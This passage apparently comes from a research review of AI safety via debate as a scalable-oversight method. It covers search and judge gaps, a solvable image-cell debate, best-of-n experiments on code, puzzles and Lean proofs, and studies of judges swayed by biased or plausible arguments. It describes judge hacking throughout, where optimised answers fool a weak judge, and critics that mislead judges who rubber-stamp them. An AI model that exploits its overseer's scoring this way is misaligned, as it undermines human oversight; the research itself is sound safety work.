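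The method could be adapted to debate by treating critiques as the queries and the judge's "no" as the behaviour, with probability $1-J$. The lowest scores among 50 critiques would then give a forecast of the lowest among 5,000. With a pool of 50, however, the ten lowest scores are a fifth of the sample, which is hardly a tail. The forecast may also fail at the point where critiques start to succeed. On some programming problems, Arcadia Alignment found that critiques either computed a counterexample or tried and failed. If all 50 critiques fail, their scores are little help in predicting how the judge would react to a success.

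Importance sampling makes rare outputs more common instead of extrapolating to them. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model writes a certain answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts for one hundredth. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift the budget towards unfinished texts that seem likely to end in the rare event.

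With either method, an experimenter could estimate how often a critic writes a decisive critique, provided that the search produces some. Estimating ideal play doesn't require the weights, because a decisive critique lowers the minimum no matter which model wrote it or how rarely the original critic would have written it.

On programming problems, the hidden tests allow an even more direct check, because they supply an input on which a wrong program fails. If the critic receives that input and explains the failure to the judge, the drop in the score shows how much the sampled critics missed. This works only for true flaws, since no test suite contains the false critique that would most effectively turn the judge against a correct program.

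## Whether ideal play would pick true answers

Getting closer to ideal play is useful only if ideal play leads to correct answers. Two gaps separate a sampled debate's answer from a correct one. The search gap is the difference between the answer that sampled players choose and the answer that perfect players would choose. The judge gap is the difference between the perfect players' answer and a correct one. More samples can close the search gap but not the judge gap, which depends on the judge's scores and the rules of the game. Kovařík and Carey built their mathematical framework to study when debate favours telling the truth, which is a question about the judge gap.

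### How better search can lead to a worse answer

In an invented example, a proposer can choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. The correct answer scores 0.7 after most critiques, but 2% of the critic's attempts are false and so persuasive that they bring it down to 0.05. The wrong answer scores 0.9 after most critiques, and the 5% that expose its flaw bring it down to 0.1. By the miss probability introduced earlier, the expected values against a critic with m fresh critiques are

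$$V_m(\text{correct})=0.05+0.65\,(0.98)^m,\qquad V_m(\text{wrong})=0.1+0.8\,(0.95)^m.$$

| Critiques m | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Proposer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 0.860 | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.579 | Correct |
| 37 | 0.358 | 0.220 | Correct |
| 125 | 0.102 | 0.101 | Correct |
| 200 | 0.061 | 0.100 | Wrong |
| Ideal play | 0.050 | 0.100 | Wrong |

A weak critic usually misses the wrong answer's flaw, so the wrong answer wins. From m = 10, the critic finds the flaw often enough to put the correct answer ahead, and the lead is largest at m = 37. Beyond m = 125, the critic usually finds both the true attack on the wrong answer and the false attack on the correct one, so the answers' scores after the attacks matter more than how easy the attacks are to find. The false attack leaves the correct answer at 0.05 and the true attack leaves the wrong answer at 0.1, so ideal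 play picks the wrong answer. Adding critiques after m = 37 brings both values closer to the ideal ones but can only change the proposer's choice from right to wrong.

A sampled critic uses an attack in proportion to how readily the model writes it, whereas a perfect critic uses the most damaging attack, however rare. Sampled debate can therefore work because the model happens to write true objections more readily than convincing false ones. Training the critic to win could change this tendency, which is a property of the model rather than the judge.

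An experiment with few critiques can't show whether ideal play would pick the correct answer. Suppose the false attack lowered the correct answer's value to 0.15 instead of 0.05. The correct answer would then lead at every m from 9 upwards and under ideal play too. But at m = 20 its value would be 0.52 instead of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the wrong answer. An experimenter who stopped at 20 critiques would see accuracy rise in both cases, even though ideal play would pick the correct answer only in the 0.15 case.

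### A debate small enough to solve

Nobody can measure the judge gap directly in free-text debates, because nobody can compute ideal play for them. The 2026 follow-up to the pixel experiment uses a game small enough to solve. The judge is a small neural network that sorts images into ten classes and sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. The proposer names a class, and the players then reveal cells. In the two-turn game, the proposer reveals two cells and the critic reveals two. In the four-turn game, they alternate, one cell at a time. The critic tries to lower the probability that the judge gives to the proposer's class. In the single-player baseline, the proposer reveals all four cells.

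There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so the experimenters could compute the judge's output for every choice on each of 10,000 test images and work backwards from the ends of the games to find the exact best moves. The images were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Each collection was used in its original form and in a "whitened" form, which removes the patterns that the simplest classifiers rely on, making six sets in total.

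The proposer in this game has no preference for the truth. It names whichever class has the highest value against the judge.

Four cells can carry enough information for a good verdict. A second network classified the whole image, and a helper then picked the four cells that best persuaded the judge of that class. The judge's accuracy fell short of that network's by at most 0.2 percentage points on digits and clothing and 2.3 points on whitened photographs. With four random cells, the judge was right only 31% to 67% of the time. Well-chosen cells could therefore help a great deal, and the experiment tests how much of that help a game between self-interested players provides.

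### Players of adjustable strength

The experimenters varied the players' strength by using quantilised players, which rank their options by value and pick uniformly at random from the top k. At k = 1 a player always takes the best option, and when k covers all the options it plays at random.

Quantilised play is similar to best-of-n. On average, the best of ten samples stands 91% of the way up the ranking, and so does a quantilised player's random pick from the top 18%. But best-of-10 occasionally picks something below the top 18%, which the quantilised player never does.

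Quantilisation comes from work on limiting the harm of optimising too hard. A player that picks from the top 10% chooses no option more than ten times as often as a random player would, so the expected harm from its choices is at most ten times that from random play. Best-of-10 satisfies the same bound, since an option can win only if one of the ten draws produces it.

Only the choice of cells is quantilised. The proposer always names the class with the highest value, given how randomly both players will reveal cells, because a class chosen at random would be right 10% of the time. As in Arcadia Alignment's nested calculation, each player knows exactly how strong the later moves will be.

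At the random end, the proposer names the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 sets of cells. On the original digits, this class is right 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a verdict on one random set. The nested calculation also averages a weak judge over many pieces of evidence when a critic at m = 1 has 50 critiques.

### Perfect play against a frozen judge

One part of the experiment used a judge whose weights were fixed after training on random sets of cells. The table shows proposer accuracy in percent.

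| Images | Random evidence | Perfect single player | Perfect debate, two turns | Perfect debate, four turns | Network that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
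| Photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

As the single player grew stronger, its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points. This is a simple form of judge hacking, in which a stronger player finds the rare sets of cells on which the judge is confidently wrong. At full strength, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than the single player, and its accuracy ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above that of random evidence.

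The players were perfect, so there was no search gap, only a judge gap. Ideal debate was about 4 points less accurate on digits and 29 points less accurate on whitened photographs than the network that saw the whole image. On three of the six image sets, ideal debate also led to the true class less often than random evidence did.

When both players were equally strong, debate was most accurate at a strength below perfect play on every image set. On whitened photographs, four-turn debate reached 44.9% accuracy at its best and 40.3% with perfect play. On the original digits, the difference was only about 0.1 points, which could be chance, especially since the experimenters picked the best strength after seeing the results. The larger drops fit the pattern in the invented example, where players of moderate strength find the truth more often than perfect ones.

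Even at its best, debate beat random evidence by less than 3 points, and by less than 1 point on four of the six sets. The experimenters conclude that the critic mainly acted as a regulariser, which keeps an optimiser away from extreme choices. It stopped the proposer from reaching the few sets of cells that fool the judge, but told the judge little that it could not have worked out by averaging. They add that random cells are informative in these images. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it, so random evidence would be a much weaker baseline in such a task.

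A stronger critic made the proposer slightly more likely to name the true class on nearly all image sets, but it made the judge's own classification less accurate, because half of the visible cells now came from a player trying to confuse it. Measuring only the judge's accuracy would therefore have made a strong critic look harmful.

### Judges trained on the game

The theory of debate assumes a judge limited only by its computing power. A judge trained only on random cells has a further weakness, because it treats cells chosen by an opponent as a fair sample. The experimenters therefore also trained judges on the game. At each step, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, and the experimenters then adjusted the judge's weights to give the true class a higher probability on the revealed cells. This requires the true labels, so it tests the mechanism and is not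 a practical method.

They tried three kinds of critic. The first only attacked, as in the frozen-judge games. The second also had to name a class right after the proposer spoke, and the third had to name one after all four cells were visible. Each kind played two-turn and four-turn games. Each trained judge had a control judge that saw the same kind of play with the cells shuffled, so it could not tell which player had revealed which cell.

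No form of debate meaningfully beat the single player. When the judge could see the proposer's class, the single player was right on 94.4% of the original digit images and the best debate on 94.1%. On whitened clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. In a separate run on photographs with a smaller search, two-turn debate led by about one percentage point, which the experimenters estimate was not statistically significant.

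With the frozen judge, a perfect single player scored 50.6% on whitened clothing, so training the judge closed about as much of the gap as adding a critic had. The comparison is approximate, because the trained judges also saw the proposer's class and their players searched only a sample of moves. Still, it suggests that the critic helped so much in the frozen games because the judge had not been trained on evidence selected by players.

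The trained judges mostly learned to choose the same class as the proposer, so their accuracy was almost identical to the proposer's. This works because the judge lowers its score whenever the visible cells contradict the proposer's claim, which is enough to remove the advantage of many lies. Shuffling the cells, which hid who had revealed each one, made little difference unless the proposer's class was also hidden. With the class hidden, in two-turn debates about the original digits with a pure critic, shuffling reduced the judge's accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0%.

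When the critic had to name a class early and the proposer's class was too strong to beat, the critic's best move was to name the same one. Which cells the judge saw then made no difference to either player's result. With the classes hidden from the judge, its accuracy on digits fell to about 58%, slightly worse than with random cells, although the proposer still named the true class 94% of the time in the two-turn game. Letting the critic wait until the end to name a class fixed this problem.

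Another design failed when its judge was trained to estimate whether the proposer's class was correct, which is the role of $J(a,c)$ in the proposer-critic game. Ten of the thirteen judges left the proposer at about 10% accuracy, no better than chance, and the best reached 20.4%, even though the judges' training error kept falling. A plausible explanation is that a judge that sees mostly false claims can predict well by giving every claim a low score, so the proposer gains nothing by making a true one. The experimenters recommend training the judge to give a probability to each possible answer, but they don't know how to do this when there are too many answers to list.

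In a text debate, a critic can explain what a piece of evidence means, but a cell carries no explanation. To approximate one, the experimenters let the players attach a one-bit message to each cell. The judges took the bits into account, but the proposer mostly used them to repeat its class, and accuracy hardly changed. The experimenters suggest that arguments may help more when a judge has all the evidence but too little computing power to use it, as with a long program or proof.

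### Why four turns lost to two

With trained judges, the four-turn games were worse than the two-turn games whenever the judge could see the proposer's class. The difference was 4 to 6 points on the original digits and 9 to 10 points on whitened clothing. The experimenters found no clear explanation, but the way they sampled moves could be the cause.

The judge changed at every step, so computing the full tree each time would have been too slow. With a fixed budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per image, players in the two-turn game took the best of 36 pairs of cells, and players in the four-turn game took the best of six cells at each turn. On average, the best of 36 ranks at the 97th percentile and the best of six at the 86th, so the four-turn players searched less effectively as well as taking more turns.

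The samples also covered 2.2% of the single player's possible sets of cells, but only 0.37% of the possible two-turn games and 0.09% of the possible four-turn games. Because some candidates were repeats, there were about 1,254 distinct evaluations for two turns and 1,181 for four.

Several results fit this explanation. With exact play and a frozen judge, four turns were never more than 0.02 points worse than two and were sometimes slightly better. The shuffled control judges also did worse with four turns, by 6 points on digits and 8 on whitened clothing. So four turns seem to have done worse because of which cells the players revealed, not because of how the judge read the order of moves. Training a single-player judge on whitened clothing with 324 sets of cells instead of 1,296 also lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 73.6%.

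These results don't settle the matter, because the exact and sampled games used different judges. The experimenters' appendix compares samples with the complete set of cells only for averages. For whitened clothing, averaging a judge's scores over 256 random sets gives 64.4% accuracy, and averaging over all 58,905 gives 64.6%. For photographs, 144 sets give 45.8% and all of them give 46.1%. So a small sample is enough to estimate an average, as the theory of sparse sampling would suggest, but these comparisons are little evidence of how well it finds the best or worst option.

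They report no game played with both sampled and exact play against the same judge. Such a test would take little compute, because a table of the frozen judge's output for every set of cells already exists. An experimenter could draw the 1,296-evaluation trees from that table and compare the proposer's choices with those under exact play. That would measure the search gap separately for two and four turns, with the judge gap known.

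### What human judges get wrong

Theorists can prove that debate rewards honesty if the judge is reliable on simple enough claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) gives a protocol for questions that break down into subquestions in a stable way, meaning roughly that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. Being honest and correct is a dominant strategy in this protocol, so it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The previous best protocol had a weaker guarantee, because it assumed that one debater commits to a strategy before the other responds. Li also proves that no protocol that relies only on human judgments can do better on the same class of problems. Protocols of this kind spare people from judging the complex question directly, but people still have to judge the simple claims correctly.

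Other studies published in October 2026 tested the judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by repeating a point planted early, adding length, using impressive jargon or committing logical fallacies. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own.

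Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The effect may therefore be smaller for unscreened manipulations. But the screened case is arguably the relevant one for debate, since a best-of-n player also keeps whatever works on a model judge.

Manipulation that helps both sides equally leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it does not make false answers win. The judge gap widens only if manipulation helps false answers, or false critiques of right answers, more than it helps true ones. The study's main statistical model estimates a single shift for both sides, so it can't show whether false critiques gained more than true ones.

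Judges were correct 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Since there were only two suspects, the first speaker won 63% of the debates when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. On these figures, speaking first mattered more than being right. However, the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which that accuser went first may have been easier. All the stories were also hard by design, because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty.

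Only 30% of the participants correctly identified the manipulated side afterwards. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These correlations suggest that how much a judge errs depends partly on what the judge looks for, though more careful readers may have done better for other reasons.

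Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a better result for people. They recruited 507 participants and chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for a true statement and the other for a false one. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but was only about 50% after conversations with a single expert. Part of the rise could have come from judges losing confidence in a wrong belief, since guessing would have brought their accuracy to 50%.

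### Errors that more model judges do not remove

The same debates had mixed effects on eight language models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of statistical significance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate could help little because the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training.

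They also gave some model judges a false belief in the judges' instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate thus seems to have strengthened the judge's existing belief, although the instructions to argue from an assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons may have confused the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief.

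Unlike voting noise, such errors do not average out when judges share them. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, majority voting was 53.8% accurate with three judges and 56.3% with seven, which is not a significant difference. This is partly by design, because half of the panels began with a majority holding the false belief. When the copies discussed the question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority did. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

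Arguments can also mislead without being intended to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studies model judges that look at an image, a question and an answer. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion. The judges read single explanations with no opponent, so a critic might have corrected some of the errors. But a proposer that samples ordinary explanations and keeps the one with the highest score can end up with a misleading one without being told to deceive.

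A critic can also change how carefully the judge works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of models on programming and logic tasks. In the three where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge's rate of verification fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. A judge that summarises criticism instead of checking it can be misled by false criticism like that which makes the correct answer lose in the invented example.

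The October studies measure how judges respond to typical arguments for assigned positions, which Carro and colleagues describe as average-case robustness. The condition for ideal play instead concerns the most damaging critique of the best correct answer. In the invented example, the false attack lowers the correct answer's average score by only 0.013, so it would barely show up in a study of unselected critiques. Debate can make a judge more accurate on average even if the judge still prefers a wrong answer under ideal play, and a judge that people can manipulate may still rank right answers above wrong ones. Testing the condition requires searching deliberately for the false critiques that most damage correct answers, and just as thoroughly for the true critiques of wrong ones.

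Restricting the players can also narrow the judge gap, because the ideal value depends on which texts the rules allow. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless such restrictions are added, and their limits of up to 150 words prevented it. A word limit rules out long misleading critiques, but also true ones that need more space to explain a subtle error.

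## What harder selection of answers, critiques and rebuttals did to accuracy

Nobody can compute ideal play for a program or a proof, but Arcadia Alignment tested how accuracy changes when the players select harder, using 28 questions. Ten are competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where a program is correct if it passes all the hidden tests. The others are ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid, and competition mathematics problems from miniF2F, for which the solver writes a computer-checkable proof in the formal language Lean.

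Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both proposer and critic without private reasoning, and Qwen3.6-35B gave one-word verdicts as the judge. The group kept only questions on which Sonnet's accuracy over eight attempts was between 5% and 60%, which left accuracy plenty of room to improve.

### Answers chosen on the judge's score alone

Without a critic, the effect of selection depended on the task. On the ARC puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points when the proposer submitted the best of twenty answers instead of its first. On the programming problems, the judge's scores rose too, but accuracy fell. In this case of judge hacking, the programs the judge scored highest were wrong more often than Sonnet's programs were on average.

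The same model judged both tasks, so the difference must come from what it had to judge. One possible reason is that for an ARC puzzle, the judge can compare the answer with solved examples and read the proposer's reasoning about the rule. For a programming problem, it mostly sees code and has to guess in one word whether the code will pass tests it can't see. Arcadia Alignment did not test this explanation.

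### Adding a critic and a rebuttal

A critic that did not select among its critiques was enough to stop the proposer from hacking the judge on the programming problems. The win rate fell and accuracy rose. The same happened on the Lean proofs. Some accuracy curves bend down slightly at the largest n. The proposer may have been starting to find answers that fool the judge even after a critique, but twenty samples are too few to tell.

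A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, bringing it close to the ceiling. Accuracy fell on the Lean proofs while the win rate rose more than before, so the rebuttals made the judge more confident in worse proofs.

The instructions to the players suggest why Lean might differ. For a program, the rebuttal has to trace the code step by step on the critic's failing input, and a reader can follow the trace. For a proof, much of the argument is about whether a lemma exists in Lean's mathematical library and what it states. The critic may claim that the lemma doesn't exist, and the proposer then replies with its supposed name and form. A judge that can't look it up has to rely on the players' claims, and the proposer speaks last. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the higher scores and lower accuracy.

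### Whether longer answers would have done as well

Debate might help partly because it produces more text, since models often do better when they write more before answering. To test this, Arcadia Alignment removed the critic and gave the proposer a thinking budget as large as the longest transcript with a critique and a rebuttal. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, although selection against the judge still led to judge hacking on two of them. Debate still beat longer thinking on the programming problems and the puzzles, but longer thinking won on Lean, which suggests that the main limit on Sonnet's proofs was too little reasoning.

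This control matches the length of one debate, but each answer's score in the tree depends on 50 critiques, or on 1,000 complete exchanges with rebuttals. A proposer with the same total number of tokens could write many more answers or think much longer about each. The comparison therefore shows that debate did better than one long chain of thought, but not whether it is the best use of the tokens.

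Letting the judge reason before voting had a smaller effect on accuracy. When Qwen reasoned in writing before each of its eight votes on the programming problems, the only sizeable change was higher accuracy for the proposer without a critic. A reasoning judge presumably finds some of the flaws that a critic would otherwise point out. Debate still helped more than the extra reasoning did, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to the critiques and rebuttals coming from a stronger model than the judge.

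The group also swapped the models, using GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as players and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges, and accuracy rose and fell in broadly the same pattern. It then drew 30 questions at random from those that Sonnet solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The rebuttal helped more on ARC than before, and the other trends held. So the results don't seem to depend on choosing hard questions, though both sets are small and the group did not vary the wording of the players' prompts.

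### Why a harsher critic made no visible difference

On all three tasks, the proposer's accuracy was about the same whether the critic picked the most damaging of ten critiques or did not select at all, although the theory of debate suggests that the critic's strength should matter a great deal. Selecting rebuttals made no clear difference either.

On the programming problems, Arcadia Alignment looked at every combination of proposer and critic strength. Without rebuttals, a stronger critic had an erratic or slightly negative effect on accuracy. With rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help a little when the proposer was also strong, but the 95% bootstrap intervals were too wide to rule out chance.

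These data don't rule out an effect of useful size. Suppose 30% of the answers to a question are right. With two samples, even a proposer with a perfect judge is right only 51% of the time, because both samples are wrong 49% of the time. That leaves little room for a better critic to help. With ten samples the limit is 97%, but if an ordinary critic already brings accuracy to 90%, a better one can add at most 7 points. That is not much more than the standard error of a single accuracy, which the earlier calculation for ten questions put at about 5 points with ten samples.

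The effect of the critic's own strength is similarly hard to measure. Weak selection of critiques barely changes the order of the answers, so it can't change accuracy much. Stronger selection can reorder them, but it leaves a smaller effective sample, which makes the measurement noisier.

Effects on individual questions can also cancel out in the average. If five of ten questions gained 8 points each and one lost 40, the average change would be zero. Something similar happened on the programming problems, where selecting critiques helped on five questions and hurt on another.

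Arcadia Alignment says that its results can't settle whether critic selection is useful, unnecessary or harmful, which is more cautious than its summary that a prompted critic and rebuttal "are sufficient on most questions". To find out, it proposes using harder questions, on which an ordinary critic leaves more room for improvement. It also proposes applying much stronger selection to the proposer's answers, until the proposer begins to exploit the ordinary critic, because a stronger critic may start to help at that point.

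### Two wrong programs

The gains on the five programming questions came from critics that worked out a numerical counterexample, which is the easiest way to convince the judge that a program is wrong. Sonnet could only just do this without private reasoning, so only some of its critiques of a program contained a counterexample, and selection could pick those out.

One of these questions, arc185_d, concerns a random walk on a tree with N arms of M vertices each. The walker starts at the centre, and the program has to compute the expected number of steps until he has visited every vertex. Sonnet's wrong program uses the formula

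$$NM(NM+N-1),$$

which it adopted because it gives 20, the correct answer for the sample with N = M = 2.

In both critiques, the critic tested the formula on the case N = 2, M = 1. In the critique that left the program's score at 0.59, the critic calculated six steps and noted that the formula also gives six. In the critique that lowered the score to 0.0, the critic calculated four steps and said the formula was wrong. The correct answer is five, because the first step takes the walker to one of the two outer vertices and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, and the program does fail on this input, but the critic's own calculation was also wrong.

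The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but it did so after reading a false calculation. A judge that answers in one word cannot work through the calculation itself, and it may have reacted mainly to the critic's confidence. An equally confident miscalculation could lead the judge to reject a correct program, and a critic that selects for low scores would choose that critique.

On the other question, abc374_e, harder selection lowered accuracy. The question describes a factory that can buy two kinds of machine and must reach a certain output at the lowest cost. The wrong program looks for the cheapest mix with a ternary search, which repeatedly compares two points and discards part of the range. This is reliable only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises, but here the cost can go up and down several times because machines come in whole numbers.

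Arcadia Alignment shows the strongest critique it found for this program. The critic correctly says that the cost need not have a single low point. It then tries two numerical examples, concedes that the program handles both, and finally insists that some larger case would break the program.

The critic came close to finding a real flaw but got its arithmetic wrong. In one example, the first kind of machine makes 2 units at a cost of 3, the second makes 3 units at a cost of 4, and the factory needs 6 units. The critic lists the costs with zero, one and two machines of the second kind as 9, 7 and 8. The correct costs are 9, 10 and 8, which rise and then fall, the pattern the critic was looking for. The program still gets this case right because it checks every option when the range is this short. If the factory needs 12 units instead, the program gives a cost of 17, although four machines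 of the second kind would cost only 16.

No sampled critique got that far, so the critic had no real refutation to select. The lowest-scoring critiques of a program were just the ones that sounded most damning to the judge, and these can hurt correct programs as much as incorrect ones. Harder selection also loses something the unselective critic had, and that loss mattered more than expected.

### Averaging many critiques or choosing the harshest

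The follow-up in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post compares averaging an answer's score over all the extra critiques with scoring the answer by the most damaging one.

Averaging over debates had a large effect on accuracy, but choosing the harshest critique added very little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. Recent work on combining many model outputs had found elaborate methods no better than a simple majority vote, so the commenter was surprised that averaging over debates did about 20 points better.

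To see how much averaging can help, suppose a right answer scores 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.5, and each score varies from critique to critique with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Critiques averaged per answer | Chance that the right answer ranks above the wrong one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 98% |

The figures assume roughly normal scores. In all three rows, the critic is equally strong and never selects a critique, and the judge gets no better at reading one. The judge only needs to favour right answers slightly on average, because repetition turns that slight preference into a reliable ranking.

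In the nested calculation, Arcadia Alignment's "unoptimised" critic, at m = 1, stands for the average over all 50 critiques. The experiments found that replacing that average with the verdict of the harshest critiques made no detectable difference. This doesn't show that one ordinary critique is as good as ten. A debate with a single critique per answer would have started from a much noisier ranking, and extra critiques would probably have looked very valuable.

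The comparison between m = 1 and m = 10 also combines two opposing effects. At m = 10 the critic is more likely to use a real counterexample, but the score averages the equivalent of about ten critiques instead of 50. On arc185_d the counterexample helped more than the reduced averaging hurt. On abc374_e the critic gained no counterexample, and the reduced averaging made it harder to separate the right programs from the wrong ones.

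Averaging removes judge errors that vary from critique to critique. But if ordinary criticism consistently favours a wrong answer because the usual objections miss its flaw, more averaging makes the wrong ranking more certain. Only a critic that finds the rare good objection and relies on it can help there. The 28 questions may have contained few such cases, because an ordinary critic can often find the flaws in these programs.

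### Debates with a single critique

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate without best-of-n, using one answer and one critic. The post accompanies *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and adds mathematics to the programming and logic tasks, for a total of eight combinations of task and models. The judge sees the full problem and the answer. Because the answers are the same in every format, the experiments measure whether the judge labels an answer correctly and can't show whether a proposer would choose better answers.

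The main comparison is with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and nobody criticises it. The judge also labels answers without seeing any argument, which is closest to Arcadia Alignment's single-player baseline. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines the judge's precision and recall for each type of answer, right or wrong, and weights the two types equally.

| Task, debater / judge | Debate with rebuttals | Critic's first message only | Consultancy | Answer alone |
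|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
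| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as gains for debate over consultancy: both logic pairings, the large Qwen pairing on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. The gpt-oss gain disappears when debate (0.746) is compared with the answer alone (0.750). In that case, the proposer's speeches lowered accuracy and the critic only restored it.

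A commenter objected that macro-F1 gives a lower score to a judge that says "correct" too often, as judges do in consultancy, even if it is no worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In reply, the group reported plain accuracy, on which debate led by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five cases. These gains were smaller than those in macro-F1 but still statistically significant.

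Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. One programming task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program accepted sums that no tree can have. Without the critic, the judge checked the program against the published samples and approved it. The critic pointed out that a tree with three vertices has a sum of at least five, so the program should reject a request for a sum of three. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

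In a gpt-oss debate, the critic was also right about how the program handled an input of zero, but the judge defended the program by citing a special case that was not in the code. On code, this judge showed signs of checking the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

Even the judges whose accuracy improved may have been following the critic more than checking it. In the three pairings on code and logic that improved, the judge's score after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's own. With the large Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 87.5% of right answers when the critic had judged correctly, and 46.6% when it had not. Elasky and colleagues suspect rubber-stamping, though questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop.

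The gain also depended on how weak the judge was without a critic. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B judge on the programming problems, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt cut the lead to 7.3 points. In both cases, accuracy without a critic rose, while accuracy with one stayed about the same. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended another answer, did not close the gap, so the extra text alone does not explain the benefit of a critic.

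### Why rebuttals added nothing there

In the pairings on code and logic where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on code and puzzles. A difference in the rules of the two games could explain the differing results.

Elasky's critic reads the answer and decides whether to agree with it. When the critic is a better classifier than the judge, that decision is useful to the judge by itself, and later speeches add little. Arcadia Alignment's critic has to attack every answer and may never concede, so the judge learns nothing from its verdict and has to tell real objections from invented ones. A rebuttal can help, for example by showing that the program prints the right output on the input that supposedly breaks it.

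The speakers in Elasky's debates also write at the same time, so neither can respond to what the other writes in that round. The two groups also measured different outcomes, which a rebuttal can affect differently. For example, a rebuttal that raises the scores of right answers from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves every verdict at "incorrect", but it can change which answer a proposer submits.

Elasky and colleagues pair the freedom to agree with a partly cooperative reward rule for future training, rather than a zero-sum one. If the two sides disagree, one wins and the other loses. If they agree, neither gets anything, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose.

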